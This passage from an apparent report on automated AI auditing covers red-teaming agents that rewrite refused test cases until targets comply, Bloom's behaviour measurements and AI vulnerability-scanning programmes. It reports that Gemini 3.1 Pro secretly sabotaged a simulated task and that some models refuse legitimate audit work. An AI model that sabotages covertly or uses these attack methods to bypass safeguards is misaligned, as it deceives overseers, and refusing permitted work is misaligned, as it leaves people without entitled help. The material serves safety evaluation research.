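Lynch and colleagues warn against using these rates to rank models, partly because of the small number of runs. A standard 95% confidence interval for 11 secret interventions in 20 runs is about 34% to 74%, and even a model with none in 20 could have a true rate of up to about 16%.

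Another reason is that the researchers had developed the scenario by adjusting it repeatedly while testing a few models, especially Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A different model might have a low rate only because nobody had looked for a version of the scenario that would provoke it. The runs are good evidence that Gemini 3.1 Pro's secret sabotage was not a one-off in this simulation, but weak evidence that the other models are safer.

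### Searching for ways to break a rule

When researchers search for rule-breaking, they already know what a failure looks like. The auditor tries to produce one, so its method includes trying repeatedly and tailoring its attempts to the target. One confirmed violation shows that the target can break the rule, but success rates from different studies are hard to compare because researchers count attempts differently.

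*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) divides red teaming between two agents. The first searches recent research for published attacks, writes code for the promising ones and adds them to a library after a trial. The second starts from a specific harmful request or a broad category of risk, writes test cases and chooses attacks from the library, guided by a record of which combinations have worked and how much computation they used. A judge decides whether the target's reply is harmful. A separate check confirms that the altered test case still concerns the original risk, since an attack could otherwise "succeed" by asking for something else.

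The researchers compared AutoRedTeamer with seven other methods on HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. They measured the share of test cases that ended in a harmful reply, regardless of how many tries each one took.

| Target | AutoRedTeamer | Best of the other seven methods |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 82% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 76% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 96% | 96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28% | 14% |

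In Zhou and colleagues' own results, another method did better than AutoRedTeamer on GPT-4o and equally well on Mixtral, although they describe their system as more successful on all four models. AutoRedTeamer has a clearer advantage in preparation, which took 82 calls to language models, compared with about 60,000 for the method that beat it on GPT-4o.

The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet show how much a success rate depends on the attacker. AutoRedTeamer succeeded on more than a quarter of the test cases, while six of the seven other methods succeeded on 5% or less. An audit that used only those six would have made the model look almost impossible to break.

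A target that can send emails or edit files can do harm through its actions as well as its words. *SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for auditing such agents. The system reads the list of tools available to the target and works out specific kinds of harm they make possible, such as leaking a password. For each kind, it writes several test cases and tries to make each one different from the earlier ones. It can vary the sequence of tools the target would use or the source of the harmful request, which may be the user or something the target reads, such as an email.

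If the target refuses a test case, a second model analyzes the record of the target's actions and rewrites the case, up to three times. Each rewrite must keep the original harm and intent.

SIRAJ tested 16 agents on four categories of risk each, with 30 test cases per category, for a total of 1,920 cases. Each set of 30 covered an average of 28.4 different sequences of tool use, compared with 15.6 when a model wrote 30 cases without seeing the earlier ones. An existing fixed benchmark covered an average of 5.8, but it had only 429 cases in total. Cut to the same size, SIRAJ's set averaged 6.6, so most of its advantage over the fixed benchmark came from having more cases.

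Zhou and colleagues report that, against agents built on GPT-5, SIRAJ succeeded on 54% of the test cases that the target had initially refused and on 78% of all test cases. These rates imply that about half of the original cases led to unsafe behaviour without any rewriting. The researchers set the targets' reasoning effort to its lowest level to save money, so neither rate necessarily applies to the models at their usual settings.

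The team also trained a small model, with 8 billion parameters, to do the rewriting, first on successful attempts by DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and then through trial and error. On initially refused cases, its average success rate was 6 percentage points higher than DeepSeek-R1's. When DeepSeek-R1 received a prompt that organised its reasoning in the same way, the difference shrank to half a point. The small model did worse than DeepSeek-R1 against agents whose tools were all absent from its training, so it may be less reliable on unfamiliar systems.

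Dheekonda and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode automated audit setup. A person describes the goals in ordinary language, and an agent chooses the attacks, runs them, scores the replies and writes up the findings. Their agent ran 674 attacks aimed at 68 harmful goals on Meta's Llama Scout model in about three hours.

The attack success rate of about 85% is 573 "findings" divided by 674 attacks. The researchers also sorted the attacks by outcome. The target fully complied in 401 cases, partly complied in 20 and refused in 253. Since only 421 attacks led to any compliance, at least 152 of the 573 findings must come from attacks that the target refused. The researchers rated exactly 152 findings as low severity. The success rate is 59.5% if only full compliance counts, and 62.5% if partial compliance counts too.

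Llama Scout is also a mid-sized model from April 2025, so even the lower figure reveals little about the leading models of 2026. The researchers did not compare their agent with human experts. Dheekonda said in Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* that skilled people still do better when a test needs long planning or an unfamiliar kind of attack. An auditing model's safety training can also limit which dangers it tests for. Dheekonda said that some models refuse to run such audits because they classify the operator's goals as harmful. The team therefore used a model from Moonshot AI as both attacker and judge.

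### Measuring one behaviour with Bloom

Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, introduced an open-source tool for the third aim, measurement. A researcher describes one behaviour and can add example transcripts. The tool then works in four stages:

1. A model expands the description into a fuller account of the behaviour and how it might appear.
2. It invents scenarios that could bring the behaviour out, each with its own setting, system prompt and, where needed, a simulated user.
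3. An auditor plays out the scenarios, inventing the user's messages and the tools' results as in Petri but without any rollback.
4. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears, and another model writes a report on the whole set.

Bloom's main result is the *elicitation rate*, the share of conversations that score at least 7. Bloom can also report the average score, because a target that scored 6 in every conversation would have an elicitation rate of zero.

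The researchers measured four behaviours in 16 models. For each model and behaviour they generated three sets of 100 conversations, or 19,200 in all. They designed, refined and generated these tests in only a few days.

A low elicitation rate for one of the four behaviours does not reliably predict a low rate for the others. In Anthropic's summary of the results, Claude Opus 4.5 had a rate of 0% for going along with a user's delusions but 43% for self-preferential bias, in which a model that should be a neutral judge favours an option linked to itself. Kimi K2 Thinking had a rate of only 2% for delusions but between 42% and 74% for the other three behaviours.

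How a behaviour is defined also limits what its rate can show. In the sabotage test, the system prompt told the target to pursue a harmful secret goal alongside its ordinary task. The results therefore show whether the target is able and willing to follow such an instruction, not how often it would sabotage work without one.

Nobody knows the true rate of these behaviours, so Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom by comparing ten models that they had given hidden instructions to behave oddly with ordinary versions. Bloom gave the altered model clearly higher scores for nine of the ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, and the researchers found from the transcripts that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the altered one. The test shows that Bloom can detect a strong difference between models, but not that a rate of, say, 20% is accurate.

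Bloom writes new scenarios each time it runs, yet the overall rate of the tested behaviour usually changed little between runs. When the researchers repeated individual scenarios, some brought out the behaviour nearly every time and some almost never did. Others brought it out in some repeats but not in others, so a single conversation is weak evidence about a scenario of this kind.

The choice of auditor could matter much more. One altered model had instructions to become more cheerful as a conversation went on. When GPT-5 was the auditor, the altered model's average score was only about 1 point above the ordinary model's, compared with about 6 points for other auditors. A weak auditor can make a behaviour seem rare, so Gupta and colleagues ask researchers to publish Bloom's configuration file, which records the description, the models and the settings, with every result.

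They also tested whether such settings change the ranking of models. They ranked four Claude models by self-preferential bias under different settings and calculated Kendall's *W*, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. *W* was 0.66 when they varied the number of example transcripts and 0.63 when they varied the length of the conversation, but only 0.38 when they varied the auditor's reasoning effort. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the least bias under nearly every setting, but the order of the other three was much less certain.

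A repeatable measure also lets researchers test what changes a behaviour. When Gupta and colleagues allowed Claude Sonnet 4 to reason for longer, its self-preferential bias fell. This was because the model more often identified the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option, not because it chose more evenly between the options.

Bloom is less suitable for experiments that must change exactly one word and keep everything else the same, because the auditor improvises. It is also a poor way to check whether a program works or a proof is correct, because the judge may not be able to tell.

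Gupta and colleagues suggest using Petri to discover a behaviour and then Bloom to find out how common it is. Anthropic combined the two tools in Petri 3.0, which also lets users modify the auditor and target separately and has an add-on, Dish, for more realistic tests. In the combined version, described in Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, a model turns the description of a behaviour into seed instructions and a scoring guide, which Petri's auditor and judge then use to run the tests. Researchers can edit the generated scenarios before the run, which gives them a chance to notice if the model has misunderstood the behaviour.

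## The case for scale, and the limit set by human review

The argument for automated red teaming has four premises:

1. There is more code and more model behaviour to examine than people can examine.
2. Machine effort is cheap, and many agents can work at the same time.
3. More searching produces more real findings.
4. Somebody can act on those findings.

If any of these conditions fails, a bigger audit does not make anyone safer. The last condition, that someone fixes the flaws, is the most doubtful, at least for software, and attackers can still find a real flaw that nobody fixes.

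### More code than people can check

curl is a hard test of the first premise, because its developers have reviewed, tested and fuzzed it for decades. From April 2019 to January 2026 the project also ran a bug bounty, which paid outsiders for reports of real vulnerabilities. It brought in 87 of them, according to a series of posts that includes Stenberg (2026), in *The pressure*. By November 2026 the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in that year alone, as Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports. The bounty total leaves out any flaws that came in by other routes, but the increase is still large. Years of careful human work had left a lot to find in fewer than 200,000 lines of code, and most software has had far less attention.

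Model behaviour is even harder to cover by hand than a codebase, which has a finite number of lines. A model will answer any message, so testers can never try every possible conversation.

The premise is therefore true, but it doesn't prove much by itself, because some of the unexamined code hardly matters. Anthropic's confirmed findings include bugs in code that is not normally reachable, and the maintainers are unlikely to fix them.

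### What a finding costs

In the conference talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) quotes an example from the security company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 in model fees and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them cost $128,000 in engineers' time. Each finding therefore cost about 9 cents to produce and $36 to review.

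Contrast Security sells security products, so it has an interest in such comparisons. However, half an hour may be too low. Stenberg says curl's team needs hours to days for each report. At four hours per finding, the same review would cost about $1 million.

Many cheap searches can also be expensive in total. Jim Zemlin (2026) reports in *Introducing Project Glasswing* that Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the programme. Zemlin runs the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects and is a partner in the programme.

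Running many agents at once also produces duplicate findings, so twice as many agents will find fewer than twice as many different flaws. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) follows the public ledger in which Anthropic records its findings. The ledger marked two findings as duplicates on 8 September and more than 1,650 on 2 November, because Anthropic had discovered that many of the flaws it had reported were the same as others it had found. Outside researchers who use similar models add more duplicates.

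### Whether more searching finds more real flaws

The best public evidence on this premise is *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), by the research group Epoch AI. It counted the publicly recorded flaws of 21 notable organisations. Flaws rated high or critical exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April 2026 and by 262% in May. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to its partners on 7 April. Epoch expected these counts to grow, since a flaw often enters the public record some time after its discovery.

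Spending on the search rose at the same time. Besides Anthropic's credits, OpenAI was paying for its own programme, Daybreak. If an organisation tripled its spending and found 3.6 times as many flaws, it would have found 20% more flaws per dollar, which might be due to a better model. If it had spent ten times as much to get the same increase, it would have found 64% fewer per dollar. Without spending figures for the 21 organisations, nobody can say how much of the rise is due to the model.

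That uncertainty is about Mythos Preview, though, and not about searching in general. On either explanation, organisations that searched more found more real flaws.

Benchmarks don't settle how much the model contributed. Epoch combined about fifteen of them into an index, on which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). But these benchmarks mostly measure how well models exploit flaws, and Epoch knew of no benchmark for finding flaws in source code on which models still had room to improve. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) cites CyberGym, where models' scores rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. CyberGym gives the model a description of each flaw and asks for an input that crashes the program, so a high score doesn't show that the model would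 have found the flaw unaided.

Epoch also found signs that earlier models were already good at this work. The startup AISLE reported that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large codebase, which weakens this evidence. Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability in curl, which other AI tools had already scanned. Epoch took this to mean that the earlier tools had found nearly everything Mythos Preview could have found.

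Even so, people kept finding flaws in curl after that scan. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, announced that the October release would fix 22 of them, one serious enough that the team moved the release forward by a few weeks. A disappointing result from one model at one time is weak evidence that further searching is pointless. Each extra finding may be worth less, though, as Stenberg notes in his talk that new findings tend to be less serious.

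Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws is probably that it produces fewer false positives and better judges which findings are serious. Both would save reviewers' time, which is the scarcest resource in the process.

### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

Anthropic's dashboard is the most detailed public record of what happens to AI-generated findings. It covers the company's own searches of open-source software, but not the flaws Glasswing's partners found in their own products. The table compares the dashboard's counts for 2 November 2026 with those for 22 May, as given in The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*.

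| Count | 22 May | 2 November | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | every distinct crash or suspected flaw, before any review |
| Reviewed | 1,900 | 6,376 | candidates that an outside security firm has assessed |
| Confirmed | 1,726 | 6,009 | reviewed findings that the firm judged real, including duplicates and bugs that maintainers won't fix |
| Reported after review | 467 | 1,862 | confirmed findings that have gone to maintainers |
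| Reported directly | 1,129 | 3,225 | findings sent without outside review, some possibly false |
| All reported | 1,596 | 5,087 | the two kinds of report added together |
| Acknowledged | 1,451 | 3,635 | reports that have had any response from a maintainer |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | reported flaws for which maintainers have since released a fix |

Maintainers received 1,862 of the 6,009 confirmed findings, or 31%. They also received 3,225 reports that had skipped outside review, in some cases at their own request. Reading the table as a funnel, in which each stage receives only what the previous one let through, would count those reports as confirmed findings and overstate the share as 85% (5,087 of 6,009).

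That leaves 4,147 confirmed findings that Anthropic had not reported. Anthropic says that it and its partners lack the capacity to report everything they confirm. The backlog is smaller than 4,147, however, because some of these findings turned out to be bugs that somebody had already reported.

Maintainers had fixed 629 of 5,087 reported flaws, or 12%, but many of the reports were recent, so the older ones give a fairer picture. Maintainers had received 1,596 reports by 22 May, and by November all of these were more than five months old, well past the usual 90 days. Even if all 629 patches were for these older reports, they would have fixed only 39% of them, and some patches must have been for newer reports. This estimate is rough because Anthropic has since removed duplicates from its totals, and its patch count misses some fixes that maintainers didn't announce. Even a released patch protects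 only the users who install it.

VulnCheck is harsher, and calls it damning that nearly 12,000 new findings between 8 September and 2 November were matched by only 15 new fixes. It counts only ledger entries marked as fixed, of which there were 217 in November. The dashboard's own total was 629, so the ledger's label evidently misses many patches. VulnCheck also notes that only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities it had traced to Anthropic were known to have been exploited. That may mean the flaws were of little use to attackers, but it could also mean that defenders fixed them first.

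A better-founded criticism is that the backlog is growing. Between 22 May and 2 November, Anthropic's models added about 91 candidates a day, while the outside firms reviewed about 27. By November, roughly 28,000 candidates had not been reviewed by an outside firm or sent directly to a maintainer. The firms would need nearly three years to review them at that pace, even if the models found nothing more.

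### The people who receive the reports

The reports were bad at first. For years, more than 15% of the submissions to curl's bug bounty had proved to be real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5% as people sent in reports that language models had largely made up. Stenberg's talk describes one that named a nonexistent function and included an invented debugging session for a crash that never happened. Such reports could take a long time to disprove, and answering them wore the team down. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026 to remove the incentive.

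From about March, the reports curl received became mostly accurate, but by May they were arriving at more than one a day, twice the rate of 2025. For each one the team has to check the claim, judge how serious it is, write a fix and work out when the mistake entered the code. A confirmed vulnerability also needs a public advisory. Stenberg wrote that this took up almost all his working days, and that his wife had for the first time raised concerns about his hours.

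According to Stenberg's talk, better reports take more of the team's time than poor ones. The better reports are usually right about the code but often wrong about whether the problem affects security, and only someone who knows the program well can tell. The talk lists 28 projects under the same strain, including the Linux kernel, Firefox, Python and Wireshark.

Some projects still receive poor submissions. In *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, Zorz (2026) reports a Linux Foundation survey in which large projects were the worst affected and their maintainers ranked burnout as their top concern. In *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, Zorz (2026) describes a warning from authors at the ACM, a computing society, that AI coding tools are adding review work at projects that often lack reliable funding.

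In May, Anthropic acknowledged that several maintainers were severely short of capacity and that some had asked it to slow its disclosures. A high or critical flaw found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. At that rate, a maintainer working on one flaw at a time could fix six in 90 days, but only two in the 30 days that Anthropic will allow for such flaws from January 2027.

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) concedes that the shorter deadlines may put more pressure on maintainers. Anthropic shortened them because it increasingly sees other people rediscover the same flaws. A 90-day wait made sense when a flaw was likely to stay secret for months, but now an attacker with a similar model may find it while the maintainers are still working on it. Anthropic will allow more time for flaws that nobody can fix quickly, such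 as those in critical infrastructure.

Slowing down the reports and speeding up publication both carry risks, and neither gives maintainers more time. Giving them more time would require more people or less work per report.

### Better reports and machine-written patches

Supporters of automation reply that models can do more of the work themselves. When Project Glasswing began, Zemlin argued that a tool able to both find and patch flaws could greatly reduce maintainers' burden. He reported that Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer who had been sceptical at first, now called some AI-generated patches "pretty good".

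One approach is to filter the findings before maintainers see them. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects, or about 16 per project. The findings still had to be reviewed, but two large companies did that work instead of the projects.

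Anthropic's reviewers could not keep up with its models' findings, so in October it launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends the findings without human review to maintainers of projects that agree to it. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* says the service is meant for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

curl enrolled, and on 5 November it received 45 suspected vulnerabilities in one email, along with 23 ordinary bugs. Stenberg filed the 45 over several days so that they would not swamp the team. Of these, 41 pointed to something that needed fixing, although the team classed most of them as ordinary bugs. Many came with a suggested patch. A few patches were almost exactly right, but more often somebody had to work through a very long report and write the fix. When Stenberg described the episode, 11 of the problems were still open, and he was wondering whether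 curl should stay in the programme.

Another reason to doubt that patches alone will help curl much is that the team can usually fix a problem quickly once it has confirmed it, as Stenberg says in his talk. Most of the time goes into understanding the report and deciding whether it describes a vulnerability, and a patch does little to shorten that. Test cases and working demonstrations, which the new tools also produce, probably help more there.

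The security firm Trail of Bits has had somewhat better results with a programme that usually offers a patch with each report. Its *Issues found* lists 2,036 potential bugs in 70 codebases. Maintainers have accepted fixes for 466 of them, or 23%, and another 213 fixes are open. The 23% is nearly double the 12% on Anthropic's dashboard. But the two programmes cover different projects and flaws, and their reports may differ in age, so the comparison can't show that the patches caused the higher figure.

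Companies that fix their own code have moved much faster than open-source maintainers. By late May, customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans code and proposes fixes, had used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws on Anthropic's dashboard by then. Anthropic says this is because companies can change their own code directly, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers who work through the disclosure process. Mozilla, which has paid staff, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview.

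These cases suggest that machine-written patches are most useful where somebody has the time and authority to check them. Project Glasswing spent relatively little on this checking. Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source organisations to help maintainers cope, compared with the $100 million in credits it committed to running models.

### Reading the transcripts of a model audit

Audits of AI models also produce more material than people can read. Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to generate 19,200 conversations in a few days. At ten minutes each, one person would need 3,200 hours to read them, or about 80 working weeks. In practice, people mainly read the transcripts that the judge scores as worrying.

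The results of a model audit are easier to act on than those of a code audit. Most findings in a code audit are separate flaws, each needing its own report and fix. In a model audit, hundreds of transcripts may show the same behaviour, which researchers can often understand after reading a few dozen. A developer that audits its own model can change the training or the system prompt without waiting for volunteers. One change may affect the behaviour seen in all the transcripts, though the developer has to rerun the audit to find out whether it worked.

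The harder problem is the transcripts that nobody reads because the judge scored them as harmless. Reviewers can check a random sample, but the sample has to be large if failures are rare. Suppose the judge clears 10,000 transcripts, and reviewers read 300 of them without finding a failure. They can then be 95% confident that the judge missed no more than about 100 failures. To lower that limit to 10, they would need to read about 2,600 transcripts without finding a failure.

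The ten-minute estimate is also too low for many audits of agents, where the target may make dozens of tool calls and read long files before it does anything wrong. Researchers can have another model summarise the transcript, but the summary may leave out the evidence they were looking for.

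## Coverage and what a clean result shows

Even if reviewers had unlimited time and the judge never made a mistake, an audit could find nothing either because the target has none of the flaws the auditor looked for or because the auditor looked in the wrong places. To tell which is more likely, a reader needs to know the audit's coverage, meaning how much of the space of possible flaws or behaviours it examined.

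### What there is to cover

Coverage has several dimensions, which differ for code and for models.

| Target | Dimension | What it counts | What a thorough audit can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Files | files or functions the auditor read | flaws that depend on how two files interact |
| Code | Execution paths | sequences of steps the program took during testing | paths that need unusual inputs or build options |
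| Code | Classes of flaw | kinds of mistake the auditor looked for | kinds that nobody listed |
| Model | Behaviours | kinds of conduct the judge scored | conduct with no entry in the scoring guide |
| Model | Contexts | roles, tools and settings the auditor created | settings that users create later |
| Model | Languages | languages the auditor wrote in | failures that appear only in other languages |
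| Model | Length of interaction | number of turns or actions before the test ended | failures that appear only in longer sessions |

An audit can have good coverage on one dimension and poor coverage on another. An agent that reads every file in a repository has complete file coverage, but if it looks only for memory errors, it will miss a missing permission check in a file it has read. Covering every execution path is rarely possible. A function with 20 independent yes-or-no decisions has 2²⁰ paths, or about a million, so programmers usually just count the lines or branches that ran at least once.

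Testing a model for ten behaviours across 50 contexts, 20 languages and five conversation lengths means covering 50,000 combinations. A repository has a definite number of files, but nobody has a complete list of the contexts in which people might use a model, so any coverage percentage for a model only measures coverage of a list that somebody chose.

The number of tests measures effort, but it doesn't show how many different situations were tested, because a thousand conversations may all test the same one. Repeated tests help estimate how often a behaviour occurs in that situation, but they provide no information about others.

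A test can also finish without testing the behaviour it was written to test. When Anthropic revised Petri's scenarios to make the opportunities for misbehaviour less obvious, some targets missed or ignored those opportunities. The transcript of such a run looks clean, but the target never faced the choice the scenario's author intended.

Recall, the share of existing flaws that an audit finds, would be a more direct measure of what the audit missed. But nobody knows the total number of flaws outside contests that plant them, such as DARPA's. Even DARPA's figure applies only to flaws that resemble the planted ones.

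### What 2,100 clean tests rule out

When a set of tests finds no failures, statisticians can still put an upper limit on the failure rate. If a behaviour occurs in a share *p* of interactions, the chance that *n* independent tests all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on a model's failure rate after n clean tests is about 3 ÷ n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 2,100 clean tests, the limit is about 0.14%. A model with that failure rate would misbehave about 1,400 times in a million similar interactions. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million clean tests.

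The rule assumes that the tests are independent, which they often aren't. If the 2,100 tests are 21 scenarios run 100 times each, and the target tends to either fail or pass a given scenario nearly every time, the audit has made only about 21 independent observations. The upper limit is then failure in about 13% of similar scenarios. The rule also assumes that the judge recognises every failure. A judge that misses one failure in five raises the original limit from 0.14% to 0.18%.

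The word "similar" matters even more, because the calculation applies only to the population from which testers drew their sample. Red teamers rarely draw scenarios at random from ordinary use. They choose ones they expect to make the target fail, so a clean result may be more reassuring about ordinary use than the formula suggests. But they may also have left out an ordinary situation in which the target fails, and the formula can't account for either possibility.

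### Forecasting failures too rare to appear

The rule of three gives every clean reply the same weight, although some prompts may have come much closer than others to causing a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these near misses to predict failures in a much larger set of queries.

A query's *elicitation probability* is the chance that a single reply to it will show the behaviour being tested for. A query with a probability of 1 in 10,000 will almost certainly look safe to someone who tries it once. But if users send 10,000 such queries, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

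The researchers then take the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set, convert each to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and compare the scores with how rare such high-risk queries are. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes, suggests that the scores should rise in a roughly straight line as the logarithm of rarity increases. The researchers fit that line and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

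In an invented example, the tenth riskiest of 1,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴), and the riskiest has a probability of 1 in 100 (10⁻²). The exponent halves, from −4 to −2, between the top 1 in 100 queries and the top 1 in 1,000. If the line stays straight, the exponent will halve again with each tenfold increase in the number of queries. The riskiest of 10,000 queries would then have a probability of about 1 in 10 (10⁻¹), and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 3 (10⁻⁰·⁵). Testers who collected one reply to each of the original 1,000 queries would probably have seen no failures.

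Jones and colleagues tested the method by having a Claude model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is useful for deciding whether a problem is likely to appear at all, but if the forecast is 1 in 1,000, the true risk could still be 1 in 100. Over a wider range of sample sizes, their forecasts for the riskiest query were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than ones that are too high because they give developers false confidence.

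In most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, since they could calculate it without generating many replies. In a smaller test with whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the riskiest query would succeed in more than half of attempts.

The method can also help red teamers decide how to spend their budgets. Jones and colleagues used it to choose between a cheap model that could write many queries and an expensive one that could write fewer. Using the forecasts, they picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the more common winner. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, they picked correctly 79% of the time.

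All of this assumes that queries in deployment are of the same kind as those in the test. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the model's replies, and their tests used 2024 models and at most a thousand times as many queries as they started with. Their method can make a small sample more informative about a larger one from the same source, but it doesn't extend an audit to new behaviours or contexts.

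### Estimating how many flaws remain

When auditing code, people usually want to know how many separate flaws are left. They can estimate this with capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals and software engineers have long used to check code inspections. Two auditors search the same code independently, and the overlap between their findings shows roughly how thorough they were.

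If one audit finds 40 flaws, another finds 30, and 12 are the same, the estimate is

total ≈ (40 × 30) ÷ 12 = 100

The second audit found 30 flaws, including 12 (30%) of the 40 that the first had found. If it also found 30% of all the flaws in the code, the code has 100 flaws in total. Together the audits found 58 different flaws (40 + 30 − 12), so about 42 would remain. The estimate is imprecise even when the method's assumptions hold. With an overlap of only 12, a standard 95% interval for the total runs from roughly 65 to 130.

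The assumption most likely to fail is that the two audits find flaws independently. Some flaws are easier to find, and both auditors will tend to find those. The next example also has 100 flaws and audits that find 40 and 30 of them, but half of the flaws are easy to find and half are hard.

| Flaws | Number | First audit finds | Second audit finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 30 | 25 | 15 |
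| Hard | 50 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 30 | 16 |

The overlap has risen to 16, so the formula gives a total of 75, which would leave 21 flaws still to be found. The actual number is 46. Flaws that neither auditor can recognise make the estimate even worse. If the code contained another 100 of them, the audits' results would be the same and the estimate would still be 75.

Two runs of the same model probably share many blind spots, and two different models may share some because their training data includes much of the same public code and writing. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of a thorough audit than it seems.

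The estimate can also be too high. A fuzzer and a language model that specialises in permission checks may share almost no findings, even if each has found nearly everything of its own kind. Unrecognised duplicates also inflate the estimate, because they make the overlap look too small. GitHub warns that a second run can produce entirely different findings. In that case the formula gives no finite total, but the lack of overlap still suggests that a single run finds only a small part of what is there.

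Public records seldom contain enough information to use the method properly. An April 2026 security release of OpenSSL, the library that encrypts much of the web's traffic, credited AISLE with finding five flaws and Anthropic with finding one. Fort reports in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that Anthropic's flaw was also among AISLE's five. The formula would therefore give a total of five flaws, which would mean that none were left to find. An overlap of one flaw is far too small to support that conclusion, and the credits may not include everything that either company found.

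### Flaws found after an empty scan

curl provides the best-documented case of flaws that remained after a clean result. On 24 August 2026, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in the code and that OpenAI's scanning tool, Codex Security, showed an empty list. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, describes what happened next. Within days, AISLE had sent the project 29 reports, and the curl team had accepted six of them as vulnerabilities serious enough for a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws. All six were of low severity.

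Stanislav Fort founded AISLE, which sells code audits and so has a commercial interest in this comparison. But Stenberg had published the empty results before AISLE's findings came in, and curl's maintainers decided which findings were real.

The October release fixed 24 more vulnerabilities, and AISLE says its audit found 18 of them. Stenberg's *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026) confirms that the company has found 35 published vulnerabilities in curl over about a year, more than any other group or person. All but one of the 24 were of low severity, and some may have entered the code after the August scans. The exception was a high-severity flaw, the most serious in curl in three years. The Hacker News' *curl Patches HTTP/2 Upload Flaw After PoC Demonstrates Client-Side Code Execution* (2026) reports that it had been in every release since February 2025, so it was already in the code in August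 when tools from two leading AI companies found nothing more to report.

Fort attributes AISLE's results to the system the company built around ordinary models to divide up the search and filter the findings. Stenberg also credits the company's engineers, who he says spent a lot of time and energy on curl. Neither account compares how long the different tools ran or how much they cost, so the case can't show that AISLE's system is better for the same effort. But it shows that an empty list from two strong tools was poor evidence that curl had no more vulnerabilities.

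AISLE's audit also missed flaws, or the code gained new ones afterwards. By 24 October, ten days after the release, the curl team had confirmed another thirteen vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. AISLE may have reported some of these too. In November the team confirmed five of the 45 suspected vulnerabilities from Anthropic's OSS Scanner, all of low severity. Less than three months earlier, Anthropic's own tools had found nothing.

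The change may be due to a different model (Anthropic doesn't say which one OSS Scanner uses), a different harness, or new code. Stenberg says the project merged more than 300 changes in a little over three weeks that autumn, about 200 of them bug fixes. Each change can introduce a new flaw, so a clean result for one version soon becomes less informative about the current one.

The evidence from FreeBSD is weaker. Fort says AISLE found three vulnerabilities there after Anthropic had finished scanning and after the flaws Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview had been fixed. One of the three could give an attacker on the local network full control of some machines. FreeBSD's advisories name only AISLE as the reporter, which Fort takes as strong evidence that Anthropic had not found these flaws. But Anthropic has not yet reported thousands of its confirmed findings in open-source software,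 so its model may have found these three as well.

Fort also cites the Vulnerability Initiative at UC Berkeley, which tracks published flaws that AI agents have found. By his account, AISLE ranks first in three of the initiative's eight categories: the total number of flaws, the variety of types, and coverage of the most dangerous types on a standard list. In a forum comment, Fort adds that AISLE also ranks above Anthropic in the number of critical flaws.

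The variety of types among an organisation's findings is a useful measure, because an organisation with many findings of one type may have searched for little else. However, the tracker counts only published findings. It does not record the flaws an auditor missed or how much code the auditor searched, so a high rank is not a measure of recall. The ranking also favours organisations that publish quickly.

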